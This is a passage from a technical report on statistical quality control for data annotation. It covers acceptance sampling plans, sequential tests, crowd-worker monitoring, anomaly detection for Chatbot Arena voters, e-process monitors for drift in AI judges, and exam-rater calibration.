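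In sequential sampling, the developer decides after each label whether to accept the batch, reject it or check another label. The method uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The test keeps a running total of the evidence that the batch is bad. In the binomial version, each wrong label adds ln(*p<sub>r</sub>*/*p<sub>a</sub>*), and each right label adds ln((1 − *p<sub>r</sub>*)/(1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*)), which is negative. The developer rejects the batch when the total reaches ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) and accepts it when the total falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)). These boundaries keep the two risks close to their chosen values.

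With the rates and risks used above, a wrong label adds 0.916 to the total and a right one subtracts 0.031. The total has to reach 2.77 for rejection or −1.56 for acceptance. Four wrong labels in a row are enough to reject a batch, and 51 right ones are enough to accept it. Each wrong label delays acceptance by about 30 labels.

If the true error rate lies in the indifference zone, the total can stay between the boundaries for a long time. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size and applying its limit on errors. They call this curtailment. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends sequential testing theory to a mixture of AI scores and human labels, aiming to reduce the number of human labels needed.

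### Replays on two corrected datasets

Klie and colleagues believe they were the first to study acceptance sampling for annotation. They criticise annotation projects for choosing inspection samples without justification and reporting the error rate as a single figure. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong in a batch of 1,000, an inspector who checks 100 of them can estimate the error rate only to within about four percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. Checking 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points.

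They compared two ways of doing better. One is to estimate the error rate with an exact confidence interval, choosing a sample large enough to make the interval narrow. The other is acceptance sampling. They used two sets of requirements:

| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable error rate, *p<sub>a</sub>* | 1% | 2% |
| Unacceptable error rate, *p<sub>r</sub>* | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk, *α* | 1% | 5% |
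| Consumer's risk, *β* | 10% | 20% |
| Confidence interval, either side | 1 point | 2 points |

In one calculation for a batch of 1,000 labels, acceptance sampling can need up to 50 per cent fewer inspected labels than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. Curtailed sequential sampling gave the largest reduction. Part of the reduction comes from deciding only whether to accept the batch, without estimating its error rate. The size of the reduction also depends on how narrow an interval the developer wants.

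Some of the paper's published plans do not match their stated settings. The caption for the relaxed comparison gives a single plan with a sample of 425 and eight allowed errors. That plan would reject about half of all batches with 2 per cent errors, but the relaxed settings limit this to 5 per cent. The stated settings lead to the plan derived above, with a sample of 175 and six allowed errors. A consumer's risk of 10 per cent instead of 20 leads to a sample of 245 with eight allowed errors, so 425 is probably 245 with two digits swapped. The paper's strict plan also fits half the stated consumer's risk, 5 per cent instead of 10, as do the single-plan sample sizes in its replays. The comparison probably still holds, but a developer should recalculate a plan from the inequalities instead of copying one.

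For the replays, Klie and colleagues took two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had already identified. CoNLL 2003 marks the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences (6.42 per cent) contained a mistake. IMDB labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 499 of 24,799 labels (2.01 per cent) were wrong. Klie and colleagues drew random samples from each dataset 1,000 times, applied every plan and counted how often it accepted the data. These are the average numbers of items inspected:

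| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double, full | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, full | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, curtailed | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval, assuming *p<sub>a</sub>* | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, assuming *p<sub>r</sub>* | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

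Nearly every replay on CoNLL correctly ended in rejection, because the error rate was above both unacceptable levels. Sequential sampling rejected the data after fewer than 100 sentences. On IMDB the strict results were inconclusive, because the error rate of 2.01 per cent lies in the middle of the strict indifference zone. Under the relaxed settings most plans usually accepted the data. The exception was sequential sampling without curtailment, which also inspected twice as many labels as the single plan.

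The advantage over confidence intervals therefore depends on the data. Curtailed sequential sampling needed the smallest sample or close to it in all four columns. Single sampling did not always need fewer labels than the confidence intervals. On IMDB with relaxed settings, it needed 305 labels, while one of the intervals needed 260.

These results come from calculations and replays on ordinary labels with known errors. Nobody used the verdicts to run an annotation project, and Klie and colleagues call for trials in real ones. The theory also assumes that errors are independent. Mistakes within a sentence tend to occur together, so Klie and colleagues counted whole sentences in CoNLL instead of individual names. A developer of preference data might have the same problem with several pairs of responses to one prompt, and could sample prompts instead of pairs. Klie and colleagues prefer random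 samples to software that flags suspicious labels, because a sample full of suspicious labels gives a biased error rate.

Preference labels are also noisier. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites noise rates above 20 per cent in many preference datasets. At those rates, every plan in the table would reject almost every batch. A developer could raise the two thresholds, but random variation is larger at higher error rates, so inspection would need more labels. With risks of 5 and 10 per cent and a large batch, separating an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent takes about 300 inspected labels, while separating 20 per cent from 23 per cent takes about 1,600.

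### The chance that an accepted batch is bad

Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch, given that the batch is bad. People often mistake it for the chance that a batch is bad, given that they accepted it. Klie and colleagues define it correctly but then make a similar mistake, writing that an accepted batch has an error rate below *p<sub>a</sub>* "with a chance of *β*".

The second chance depends on how many bad batches arrive in the first place. Suppose every batch has either 2 or 5 per cent errors, and the developer uses the plan with 175 inspected labels, which accepts 95.5 per cent of the first kind and 19.8 per cent of the second. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted batches that are bad:

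| Bad batches among those that arrive | Bad batches among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 65% |

The consumer's risk is 20 per cent in every row. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) instead designs tests around the second kind of probability, which requires the tester to state beforehand how likely each quality level is. A developer with a year of inspection records could do that, but one who has just hired a vendor would be guessing.

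The acceptable rate causes similar confusion. Michel Baudin's blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) explains that a plan's "acceptable quality limit" is the worst quality that the plan will pass 95 per cent of the time, and says that most people mistake it for an upper bound on defects in accepted goods. A plan with a limit of 1 per cent may still pass half of the batches that are 10 per cent defective.

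Factories can guarantee a limit on the average defect rate of goods leaving inspection by checking every item in a rejected batch and replacing the bad ones. Dodge and Romig drew up tables for this. In the textbook's example, the inspector checks 50 items from each batch of 2,000 and accepts the batch if no more than two are bad. If 5 per cent of incoming items are bad, about 2.6 per cent of outgoing items are, which is roughly the worst average the buyer can get. If 10 per cent of incoming items are bad, the outgoing rate falls to 1.1 per cent, because the inspector rejects most batches and so checks an average of about 1,780 of every 2,000 items.

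That promise holds only if the inspector can correct every bad item. Having another annotator relabel the batch, as *MultiWorldBench* does, is a weaker remedy because the new annotator also makes mistakes. If a confusing guideline caused the errors, the new labels may be no better than the first.

### When the inspector makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the inspector is always right. Suppose instead that she misses a share *m* of the wrong labels and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. If the true error rate is *p*, the share of labels she flags is

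$$p' = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose 2 per cent of the labels in a batch are wrong, and the inspector misses 20 per cent of these errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good labels. She correctly flags 1.6 per cent of the batch and wrongly flags 9.8 per cent, so the apparent error rate is 11.4 per cent. In a sample of 175 she would flag about 20 labels on average, but the plan allows only six, so this good batch has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing.

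False flags distort the apparent error rate more than missed errors do, because good labels far outnumber bad ones. If the inspector missed 20 per cent of the errors but never flagged a good label, the apparent rate would be 1.6 per cent, and the batch would pass more easily than it should.

Raising the limit on flagged labels doesn't fully solve the problem. A bad batch, with 5 per cent errors, has an apparent error rate of 13.5 per cent. The gap between good and bad batches shrinks from three percentage points to 2.1, with much more random variation around it. Even if the inspector checked all 1,000 labels, a limit that passed 95 per cent of the good batches would also pass nearly a third of the bad ones, more than the fifth that the relaxed settings allow.

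Having a second inspector check only the labels that the first one flagged helps more. A label then counts as wrong only if both inspectors flag it. If the second inspector has the same error rates as the first, the apparent share of wrong labels becomes 2.3 per cent for the good batch and 4.2 per cent for the bad one. For a large batch, the sample needed at the relaxed risks falls from about 1,500 to about 480. This works only if the inspectors make mistakes independently, because inspectors who learned the same wrong reading of a guideline will flag the same good labels.

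A false-flag rate of 10 per cent may be optimistic for preference data. On pairs that split the public 80 to 20, an inspector who flags any label that differs from her own preference will flag 32 per cent of careful annotators' labels. Such differences are one reason why checking by experts works poorly, according to *How Humans Help LLMs*. An inspector's flags are more reliable if she flags only clear breaches of the instructions, such as preferring a response with an invented citation when the guidelines put accuracy first. She can then use the sample to measure how well annotators follow the guidelines rather than whether they share her taste.

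### When a sample carries no information about the rest

Wheeler (2014) points out in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1* that judging a batch from a sample means extrapolating from the measured items to the unmeasured ones. In the discussion below the article, he describes a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour and accepted or rejected all of them based on six. If 10 per cent of the pieces were defective, a random sample of six would contain no defects 53 per cent of the time.

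The statistician Alexander Mood showed in 1943 that a sample of any size reveals nothing about the rest of the batch if each label is wrong with the same known probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of errors among the *n* inspected labels is then independent of the number among the *N* − *n* uninspected ones, just as the first 20 tosses of a coin are independent of the next 80. Whatever the inspector finds, the expected number of errors in the remainder is (*N* − *n*)*p*.

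If a vendor's annotators have a constant error rate of 3 per cent, the plan with 175 inspected labels rejects 27 per cent of their batches. The uninspected labels in the rejected batches have the same average error rate as those in the accepted ones, so sending the rejected batches back improves the data only by removing the errors that the inspector found.

This is consistent with the two inequalities, because a batch with 50 errors will still fail about 80 per cent of the time. But when every label has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the number of errors in a batch of 1,000 has a standard deviation of only 5.4, so the 50-error batches that the plan protects against almost never arise.

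Sampling can even mislead if batches vary less than they would by chance. Suppose a vendor's own checks ensure that every batch of 1,000 labels contains exactly 30 errors. If the inspector finds two of them, 28 remain among the 825 uninspected labels, a rate of 3.4 per cent. If she finds nine, 21 remain, a rate of 2.5 per cent. The developer would accept the first batch and reject the second, although more errors remain in the first.

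The result requires the developer to know the error rate. With a new vendor, the developer learns a good deal about the rate from the first samples, and therefore about labels nobody has inspected. But if the rate is constant, that information applies equally to every batch, so the developer should use it to decide whether to keep the vendor, not to treat one batch differently from another.

### Inspect everything or nothing

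Deming drew a practical conclusion from the same assumption. Let *k*<sub>1</sub> be the cost of inspecting one item and *k*<sub>2</sub> the cost of letting one bad item through. If inspection finds and corrects every error it covers, checking *n* labels in a batch of *N* has an expected total cost of

$$n k_1 + (N-n)\,p\,k_2$$

Each additional inspected label changes the total cost by the same amount, *k*<sub>1</sub> − *pk*<sub>2</sub>. Inspecting nothing is therefore cheapest when the error rate *p* is below *k*<sub>1</sub>/*k*<sub>2</sub>, and inspecting everything is cheapest when it is above. A partial sample never costs less than the cheaper of these two options. If inspection costs $1 per label and a wrong label does $20 of harm, full inspection is cheapest when more than 5 per cent of labels are wrong.

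Michel Baudin's blog calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that *k*<sub>2</sub>, the cost of a defect, is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The cost of a defective preference label is even harder to assess, because tests of the finished language model reflect all the annotators' combined work. A developer might estimate it by training on data with different amounts of deliberately added error, but the estimate would apply only to similar data and a similar model.

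SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter from a software company, says the rule minimises the average total cost under certain assumptions. The most important is that the process is steady. If control charts have already caught the out-of-control periods, the remaining batches differ only by chance, so inspection can't separate better batches from worse ones. Deming's *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* counts acceptance sampling among the important statistical methods, but raises the broader objection that it "does not build quality that is not already there".

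### Batches that differ

Error rates in real batches often differ by more than chance. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, calls a constant error rate the ideal case. In his experience, most real batches are described rather well by a beta-binomial distribution, in which the underlying rate varies from batch to batch. When the rate varies, a sample gives information about the rest of its batch, because many errors in the sample suggest that the batch came from a bad period or source.

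The effect on costs can be large. Suppose nine in ten batches have an error rate of 2 per cent, and one in ten, from a weak vendor, has a rate of 20 per cent. The average is 3.8 per cent, below the turning point of 5 per cent, so applying Deming's rule to the average would mean inspecting nothing. With the same costs as before and batches of 1,000 labels, the average cost per batch is $760 without inspection and $1,000 with full inspection.

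Now suppose the inspector checks 30 labels, and checks the whole batch only if she finds three or more errors. She catches about 96 per cent of the weak vendor's batches and unnecessarily checks only 2 per cent of the others in full. The average cost falls to about $500. This small sample is enough because the two kinds of batch have such different error rates.

The saving depends on keeping each vendor's labels in separate batches. If the labelling software shuffles the labels together before dividing them into batches, every label has the same 3.8 per cent chance of being wrong, and Mood's result applies. The same inspection rule then costs about $790 per batch, more than not inspecting at all. The textbook defines a batch as material that accumulated under uniform conditions. For annotation, that means one vendor, one period and one version of the guidelines.

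Past inspections can show whether batches differ enough to make sampling worthwhile. If the error rate is a constant 3 per cent, the number of errors in samples of 175 should have a standard deviation of about 2.3. A spread close to that over many batches suggests that the batches differ only by chance, and the developer can stop sampling them individually and choose between full inspection and none. A much larger spread suggests that some vendors or weeks have higher error rates, provided the inspectors haven't changed.

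A developer can also use the result of one batch to decide how strictly to inspect the next. Military standards from the Second World War included rules for switching between normal and stricter inspection, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a simple version. The inspector always checks 20 items. Under normal inspection, a batch passes if the sample has at most one error. After a rejection, the next batch passes only if its sample has no errors, and normal inspection returns once a batch passes. Over a long series, switching lowers the share of batches accepted from 94 per cent to 92 per cent for a vendor with 2 per cent errors, and from 52 per cent to 28 per cent for a vendor with 8 per cent errors. The inspector does no extra work, but the developer has to keep a separate record for each vendor.

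## Tests of monitoring on crowd workers, voters and AI judges

Acceptance sampling requires a finished batch. Harold Dodge designed a continuous sampling plan for production that isn't divided into batches. The inspector starts by checking every item. After *i* good items in a row, she checks only a random fraction *f* of the items that follow, and she returns to checking every item as soon as she finds a bad one.

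Kern, Thies and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic and Goal-Based Quality Management for Human-Based Electronic Services*, tested this plan on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. Workers typed out 1,176 handwritten words. The software applied the plan to each worker separately, with *i* = 6 and *f* = 23.3 per cent, aiming to let through no more than 5 per cent wrong answers. To inspect an answer, it gave the same word to other workers until one reading was about 99 per cent likely to be right.

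In the live run, 96.2 per cent of the final answers were right. The plan used an average of 1.83 answers per word, 19 per cent fewer than full inspection. But it inspected 61.6 per cent of the work, more than the 41.0 per cent predicted by a simulation on answers collected earlier. New workers stayed under full inspection while the software waited for other people's answers, a delay that the simulation did not include.

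This was an easy test. In a simulation with a looser limit of 7.5 per cent, the plan used only 1.25 answers per word and 96.5 per cent of the results were still right. The workers had all passed an entrance test and probably met the 5 per cent limit before any inspection. Worse workers would have exposed a weakness in the settings. If a worker's error rate is *p* and inspection finds and corrects every error it covers, the long-run error rate after inspection is

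$$p\,\frac{(1-f)(1-p)^i}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

With the settings in the live run, that is 5 per cent for a worker who gets 7.5 per cent of words wrong, but 9 per cent for one who gets 20 per cent wrong. Keeping the worst case to 5 per cent would require raising *f* to about 44 per cent.

Kern and colleagues restrict the method to tasks with one right answer, and even there the majority sometimes misread "fine" as "five". The method would work much less well for preference labels. An annotator who sides with the majority on 60 per cent of pairs has less than a 5 per cent chance of six agreements in a row, so the plan would require inspecting about 87 per cent of her work, however careful she was.

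### Clicks, scrolls and falling quality

Waiting for other people's answers is slow, so a few researchers have looked for faster signals. In an early example from survey research, *Quality Control in Telephone Survey Interviewer Monitoring* (Peng and Feld, 2011) applied control charts, including an EWMA, to the work of telephone interviewers. *Behavior-Based Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Feldman and Bernstein, 2014) borrowed from process control the idea of following a measure over time. It tested fifteen behavioural traces, which are records a web page can keep of how somebody works, as signals of a drop in quality.

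In a two-page paper, Feldman and Bernstein describe their results as preliminary but promising for real-time detection. The Scopus database lists two citations of the paper, and no full-scale test of their method seems to have followed.

Four years later, Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues studied a related question with more data in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*. They had 106 Mechanical Turk workers make 3,984 judgments of whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. Software logged the workers' clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, key presses, pasting and switches to other windows. The researchers then trained models to predict whether each judgment matched an expert's.

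| Information used | Correctness predicted rightly |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "correct") | 65.6% |
| Behaviour only, workers seen in training | 68.4% |
| Behaviour only, new workers | 68.8% |
| The worker's past accuracy | 69.6% |
| Past accuracy and behaviour | 70.3% |

Behavioural data therefore adds about three percentage points for a worker with no record and less than one for a worker with a record. It was more useful for combining several workers' answers. When Goyal and colleagues gave more weight to answers that the behavioural model rated more reliable, and dropped the lowest-rated ones, accuracy was 72.0 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for a simple majority vote.

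None of this tests whether the traces reveal a decline over time, which was Feldman and Bernstein's question. A worker may scroll differently from other people simply because she has a larger screen, so a change in her own scrolling would be more informative. In preference labelling, an obvious trace to follow is whether she reached the end of both responses before choosing.

### Removing workers who leave their control limits

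Saberi, Hussain and Chang (2017), in *An online statistical quality control framework for performance management in crowdsourcing*, estimated each worker's error rate and used control techniques to decide whether to keep the worker. They tested the framework on a real dataset and reported that it helped maintain the crowd's accuracy. An earlier version from the same group, *Cognition and Statistical-Based Crowd Evaluation Framework for ER-in-House Crowdsourcing System*, used synthetic data.

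The follow-up also came from the group itself. In *Quality Management of Workers in an In-House Crowdsourcing-Based Framework for Deduplication* (2019), call-centre staff decide whether two customer records belong to the same person. The framework scores them partly on gold items and partly on agreement with colleagues, using a method from Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*. If workers 1 and 2 make independent errors on a two-way choice, their error rates determine how often they agree. Three workers give three agreement rates, *a*<sub>12</sub>, *a*<sub>13</sub> and *a*<sub>23</sub>, which are enough to work backwards to worker 1's error rate:

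$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{(a_{12}-\frac{1}{2})(a_{13}-\frac{1}{2})}{2\,(a_{23}-\frac{1}{2})}}$$

In one example, worker 1 agrees with worker 2 on 15 of 20 items and with worker 3 on 13, while workers 2 and 3 agree on 16. The formula gives worker 1 an estimated error rate of 25 per cent without using an answer key. It is meant for tasks with two possible answers, so it doesn't quite fit the call-centre staff's task, which has a third option, "possibly duplicate".

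Preference labels often have two options, but the formula would count differences in preference as errors. On pairs that split the public 60 to 40, careful annotators agree 52 per cent of the time, and the formula would give each of them an error rate of 40 per cent.

After each batch, the framework compares a worker's latest error rate with limits around her weighted average. If the rate is outside the narrower limits, the framework runs further checks, such as whether it is also outside wider limits or whether the previous batch was bad too. The framework removes workers who fail any of these checks, and if too few workers remain, it brings back the removed workers with the lowest error rates.

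As with any control chart, a worker who is consistently wrong on 40 per cent of items can stay. The limits are also two-sided, so a large enough improvement could get a worker removed. Saberi and colleagues illustrate the rules with invented workers and small simulations, including one with seven workers and ten tasks, rather than with results from a call centre. They note that staff may know the gold answers or collude to agree with one another.

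### Unusual voters in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is closer to preference labelling. Visitors to the website ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer, and their votes produce a public ranking. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. They had no gold items, so they looked for users whose votes deviated from everyone else's.

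Their test compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models. Code a vote for the first model as 0 and a vote for the second as 1. If there are *N* earlier votes, of which *K* are at least as high as the new one, the new vote's p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+K}{1+N}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 earlier votes favoured the second model. Another vote for it has a p-value of 201/1,001, or about 0.20. One such vote means little, so the test combines a user's first *j* votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

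$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

Small p-values make the total, *M<sub>j</sub>*, large. For independent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, *M<sub>j</sub>* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*j* degrees of freedom, which sets the threshold. The software compares *M<sub>j</sub>* with the threshold at five randomly chosen vote counts between 1 and 100, so that a user cannot behave well just for the checks. Because each check could raise a false alarm, each uses a fifth of the permitted false-alarm rate, α.

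For the trial, the researchers picked out 25 users by hand whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes. With α at 10 per cent the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Ordinary users | 1 | 24 |

About 90 per cent of the flagged users were anomalous. Chiang and colleagues call this the true positive rate, but that term normally means the share of anomalous users who are flagged, which was only 52 per cent. The 90 per cent figure also depends on the trial having equal numbers of anomalous and normal users. If 1 per cent of users were anomalous and the test performed equally well, only about one flag in nine would be right.

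The test probably misses so many because only votes for the second model add to the total. A vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1, since every earlier vote is at least as high as 0, and so it adds nothing. For a user who has judged 50 pairs like the one above, the threshold is about 131. Each vote for the unpopular second model adds 3.2, so she has to choose it 41 times to reach the threshold. Somebody tossing a coin would choose it about 25 times and reach only 80. On evenly matched pairs, even 50 votes for the second model would add up to just 69. Ties complicate the calculation, but the test is clearly better at finding people who usually vote against the majority than people who vote at random.

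SciArena, a platform launched in 2025 where researchers vote on AI answers to scientific questions, reused the test. The test measures how far a voter deviates from the crowd, not whether her votes are correct. On Chatbot Arena, ordinary users sometimes missed factual errors that expert graders caught, so a voter who checks facts could well look unusual.

Chiang and colleagues call their procedure heuristic and suggest replacing it with e-values, the building blocks of e-processes, which would properly account for repeated checks. The versions they tried detected too little. Users cast fewer than three votes each on average, which is too few to give almost any sequential test enough evidence.

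### Did the system get worse, or did the judge change?

AI judges have no such shortage, since one judge can score thousands of responses a day. Developers use these scores to monitor the quality of a product, but when the average falls, either the product or the judge may have changed. The same ambiguity affects the clinicians' disagreements that Abou Mrad and colleagues proposed to chart.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchor items to tell a change in the judge from a change in the product. Anchor items are responses that people scored before monitoring began, and their human scores never change. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. A worse product cannot affect these old responses, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed.

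Li's monitor follows the gap with an e-process, which works like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. With the judge's score *y* and the human score *h* both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is *g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2. Its average at the start, over all the anchors, is *q*<sub>0</sub>. A gambler who suspects that the judge has become more lenient starts with one unit of money, and each anchor multiplies it by

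$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - q_0)$$

The stake *λ<sub>i</sub>* can depend only on earlier anchors, and it is capped so that the money can't go below zero. Suppose *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.50 and the stake is 1. An anchor with a gap of 0.60 multiplies the money by 1.10, and one with a gap of 0.45 multiplies it by 0.95. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't make money in the long run.

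The mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting money, however long the game lasts and however often somebody checks the total. In one of Li's datasets the judge scores five qualities, each of which may drift up or down, so ten gamblers play at once, one for each direction of each quality. Sounding the alarm when any of them reaches 100 times the starting money keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10 per cent.

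A separate e-process watches for falls in the product's own scores. The verdict depends on which alarm comes first and by how much:

- If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or no more than *W* items after it, the judge has changed.
- If the product alarm comes and the anchors stay quiet for the next *W* items, the system has got worse.
- If neither alarm comes, there is no verdict.

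The waiting period *W* matters because a judge that becomes harsher also lowers the product's scores, which can set off the product alarm before the judge has scored enough anchors.

### What Li's monitor caught

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 for assistants' answers and TL;DR for summaries. Each run fed the monitor 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. Li repeated every condition 60 times. The judge scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

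One change silently switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is slightly more lenient. Most scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On HelpSteer2, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in 60 of 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, or about 100 anchors. On TL;DR, it did so in 50 of 60 runs and missed the change in the other 10. It never attributed the change to the system, but the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it.

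Li tested the attribution rule with a harsher judge by telling the original model to mark strictly, which lowered most scores on HelpSteer2 by between 0.04 and 0.15. With *W* at 300 items, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the system in the other ten. On TL;DR, scores fell further and the attribution was correct in all 120 runs in the results table (the abstract counts 240). In half of these runs the system had also got worse, but "judge" still counts as the correct verdict under the rule. A developer who got that verdict would still have to find the fall in quality after recalibrating the judge.

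The monitor's success depended heavily on the supply of anchors. With 50 anchors instead of 200, and one check every 20 items, it detected the version switch in only 7 per cent of runs. When Li simulated a much harsher judge on HelpSteer2 with that smaller supply and *W* at 50, the monitor attributed the change to the system rather than the judge in 48 of 60 runs.

Li also gave the same anchor scores to two older methods. One was a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchors, repeated after each new one at the 5 per cent level, which Li describes as the industry default. The other was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 unchanged streams. In each cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR:

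| | E-process | Rolling z-test | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms when nothing changed | 3% / 3% | 75% / 67% | 8% / 3% |
| Detected the new version | 97% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 8% / 40% |
| Detected the stricter instructions | 97% / 100% | 73% / 83% | 65% / 100% |
| Detected a simulated drop of 0.25 | 97% / 100% | 73% / 83% | 100% / 100% |

The e-process caught the version switch in 60 of 60 runs but scores 97 per cent in this comparison, probably because the comparison excludes two alarms that came before the change. The z-test fails because every new anchor adds another 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. On HelpSteer2, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before any change.

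The Page–Hinkley test detected the version switch on HelpSteer2 no more often than it raised false alarms. That was its worst result, and it did well against larger changes. This failure is weak evidence against control charts in general, because Li tried only one design with one way of setting the threshold.

All the changes also came early, after 300 items. The e-process sets its stake based on past gaps. If it weights them all equally, it could be slow to respond to a change that comes after a year without any.

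### If people replaced the judge

Li's experiments test an AI judge against a fixed standard supplied by people. A developer of preference data would want to test the annotators instead, by having them judge anchor pairs repeatedly and using an e-process to detect whether their standards had moved. Exam boards do something similar when they have raters rescore old answers.

The waiting times would be tolerable. Suppose an annotator's error rate on anchors rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and the developer accepts a 10 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. With the best possible stake, an e-process needs about 52 anchor answers to detect the rise, or ten working days at five anchors a day. If that 10 per cent chance is shared across 1,000 annotators, it needs about 207 answers, or eight weeks. A Shewhart chart for one annotator took seven weeks and did not limit the chance of ever raising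 a false alarm.

The guarantee behind those figures assumes an exact baseline. Li has one because the original judge scored every anchor at the start and the software stored the results. But an annotator's normal error rate has to be estimated. If the developer puts it at 8 per cent when it is really 10, the game favours the gambler, whose winnings grow even though the annotator hasn't changed. With a well-chosen stake, they trigger a false alarm after about 900 anchor answers.

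Unlike an AI judge that starts afresh each time, people can also remember anchors they have already scored. Li's software drew anchors at random with replacement, so about 100 of the 240 that the judge scored in a full run would have been repeats. An annotator who recognises a pair may repeat her old answer from memory, which hides a change in her standards, or she may realise that it is a test and take more care. Using each anchor only once avoids this but requires a much larger pool. The anchors then differ in difficulty, so each needs its own expected error rate.

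Tiredness breaks the assumption of a constant average. If an annotator is reliably worse in the last hour of her shift, an e-process can adapt to bet on the late anchors and will eventually raise an alarm, even though her pattern is the same every day. A baseline that covers whole shifts doesn't prevent this unless it also accounts for the time of day.

When a team shares one e-process, a change in its membership can set off an alarm. If two lenient annotators replace two strict ones, the team's answers on the anchors shift even though no annotator's standards have changed. The alarm would be correct, because the labels really are different, but retraining the team would be the wrong response. Separate baselines for each annotator solve this, but they mean longer waits for an alarm.

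Li's attribution works because a change in the product cannot affect the anchor scores. The most serious difference with human annotators is that their anchor scores can change with the product. Annotators who spend a month reading a much better model's responses may start to find the old anchor responses poor, and score them lower or call more of the pairs ties. A developer could check for this by giving the same anchors to a second group of annotators who had not seen the new model's responses.

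## Quality procedures in operation: exam scoring and preference datasets

Exam boards were monitoring human judgment long before it was used to train chatbots. Essays and spoken answers have no simple answer key, so boards pay raters to score them against a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, has published extensively on how it supervises its raters. McClellan (2010), who then directed human scoring in ETS's research division, explained in *Constructed-Response Scoring* that this effort is needed because without consistent measurement, "we cannot use that measurement to make an appropriate decision about the examinee".

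### Calibration and seeded answers

Raters take a qualifying test before they start, much as *HPSv3*'s candidates did. On large essay tests, they typically must also pass a short calibration test before every shift, scoring answers whose scores are already settled. During the shift, scoring leaders rescore some of each rater's work, look into cases where two raters disagreed, and mix in answers with consensus scores, which serve the same purpose as gold items.

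The main worry is rater drift, a change in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) lists preventing drift, both within and between scoring periods, as one of the challenges of scoring essays.

A calibration test before every shift works like a control chart with one point per shift. Suppose the test has ten answers and the rater must match at least eight of the settled scores. A rater who matches 90 per cent in the long run fails about once in 14 shifts. If her rate drops to 70 per cent, she fails about once in 1.6 shifts. One false alarm in 14 shifts is a high rate by factory standards, but a false alarm does little harm if the rater only has to review the rubric and try again.

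ETS treats monitoring as routine. *Monitoring Individual Rater Performance for the TOEIC Speaking and Writing Tests* (2013) describes procedures in use on those English tests. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) covers qualifying tests, real-time monitoring, regular reviews of each rater, retraining, cancelling ratings and detecting drift across the whole pool of raters. It recommends no universal method or pass mark. The right threshold depends on what the test measures and how the scores affect people, and ETS expects each testing programme to justify its choice.

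Calibration assumes that there is a correct way to apply the rubric, so it suits projects in which annotators apply written guidelines, such as a rule that accuracy comes before style. Some preference projects instead collect annotators' personal opinions. Annotators for Community Alignment, the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, were instructed to rely solely on their own opinions. Training them until they agreed would have removed the differences that the project was meant to record.

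### Control charts in ETS's research

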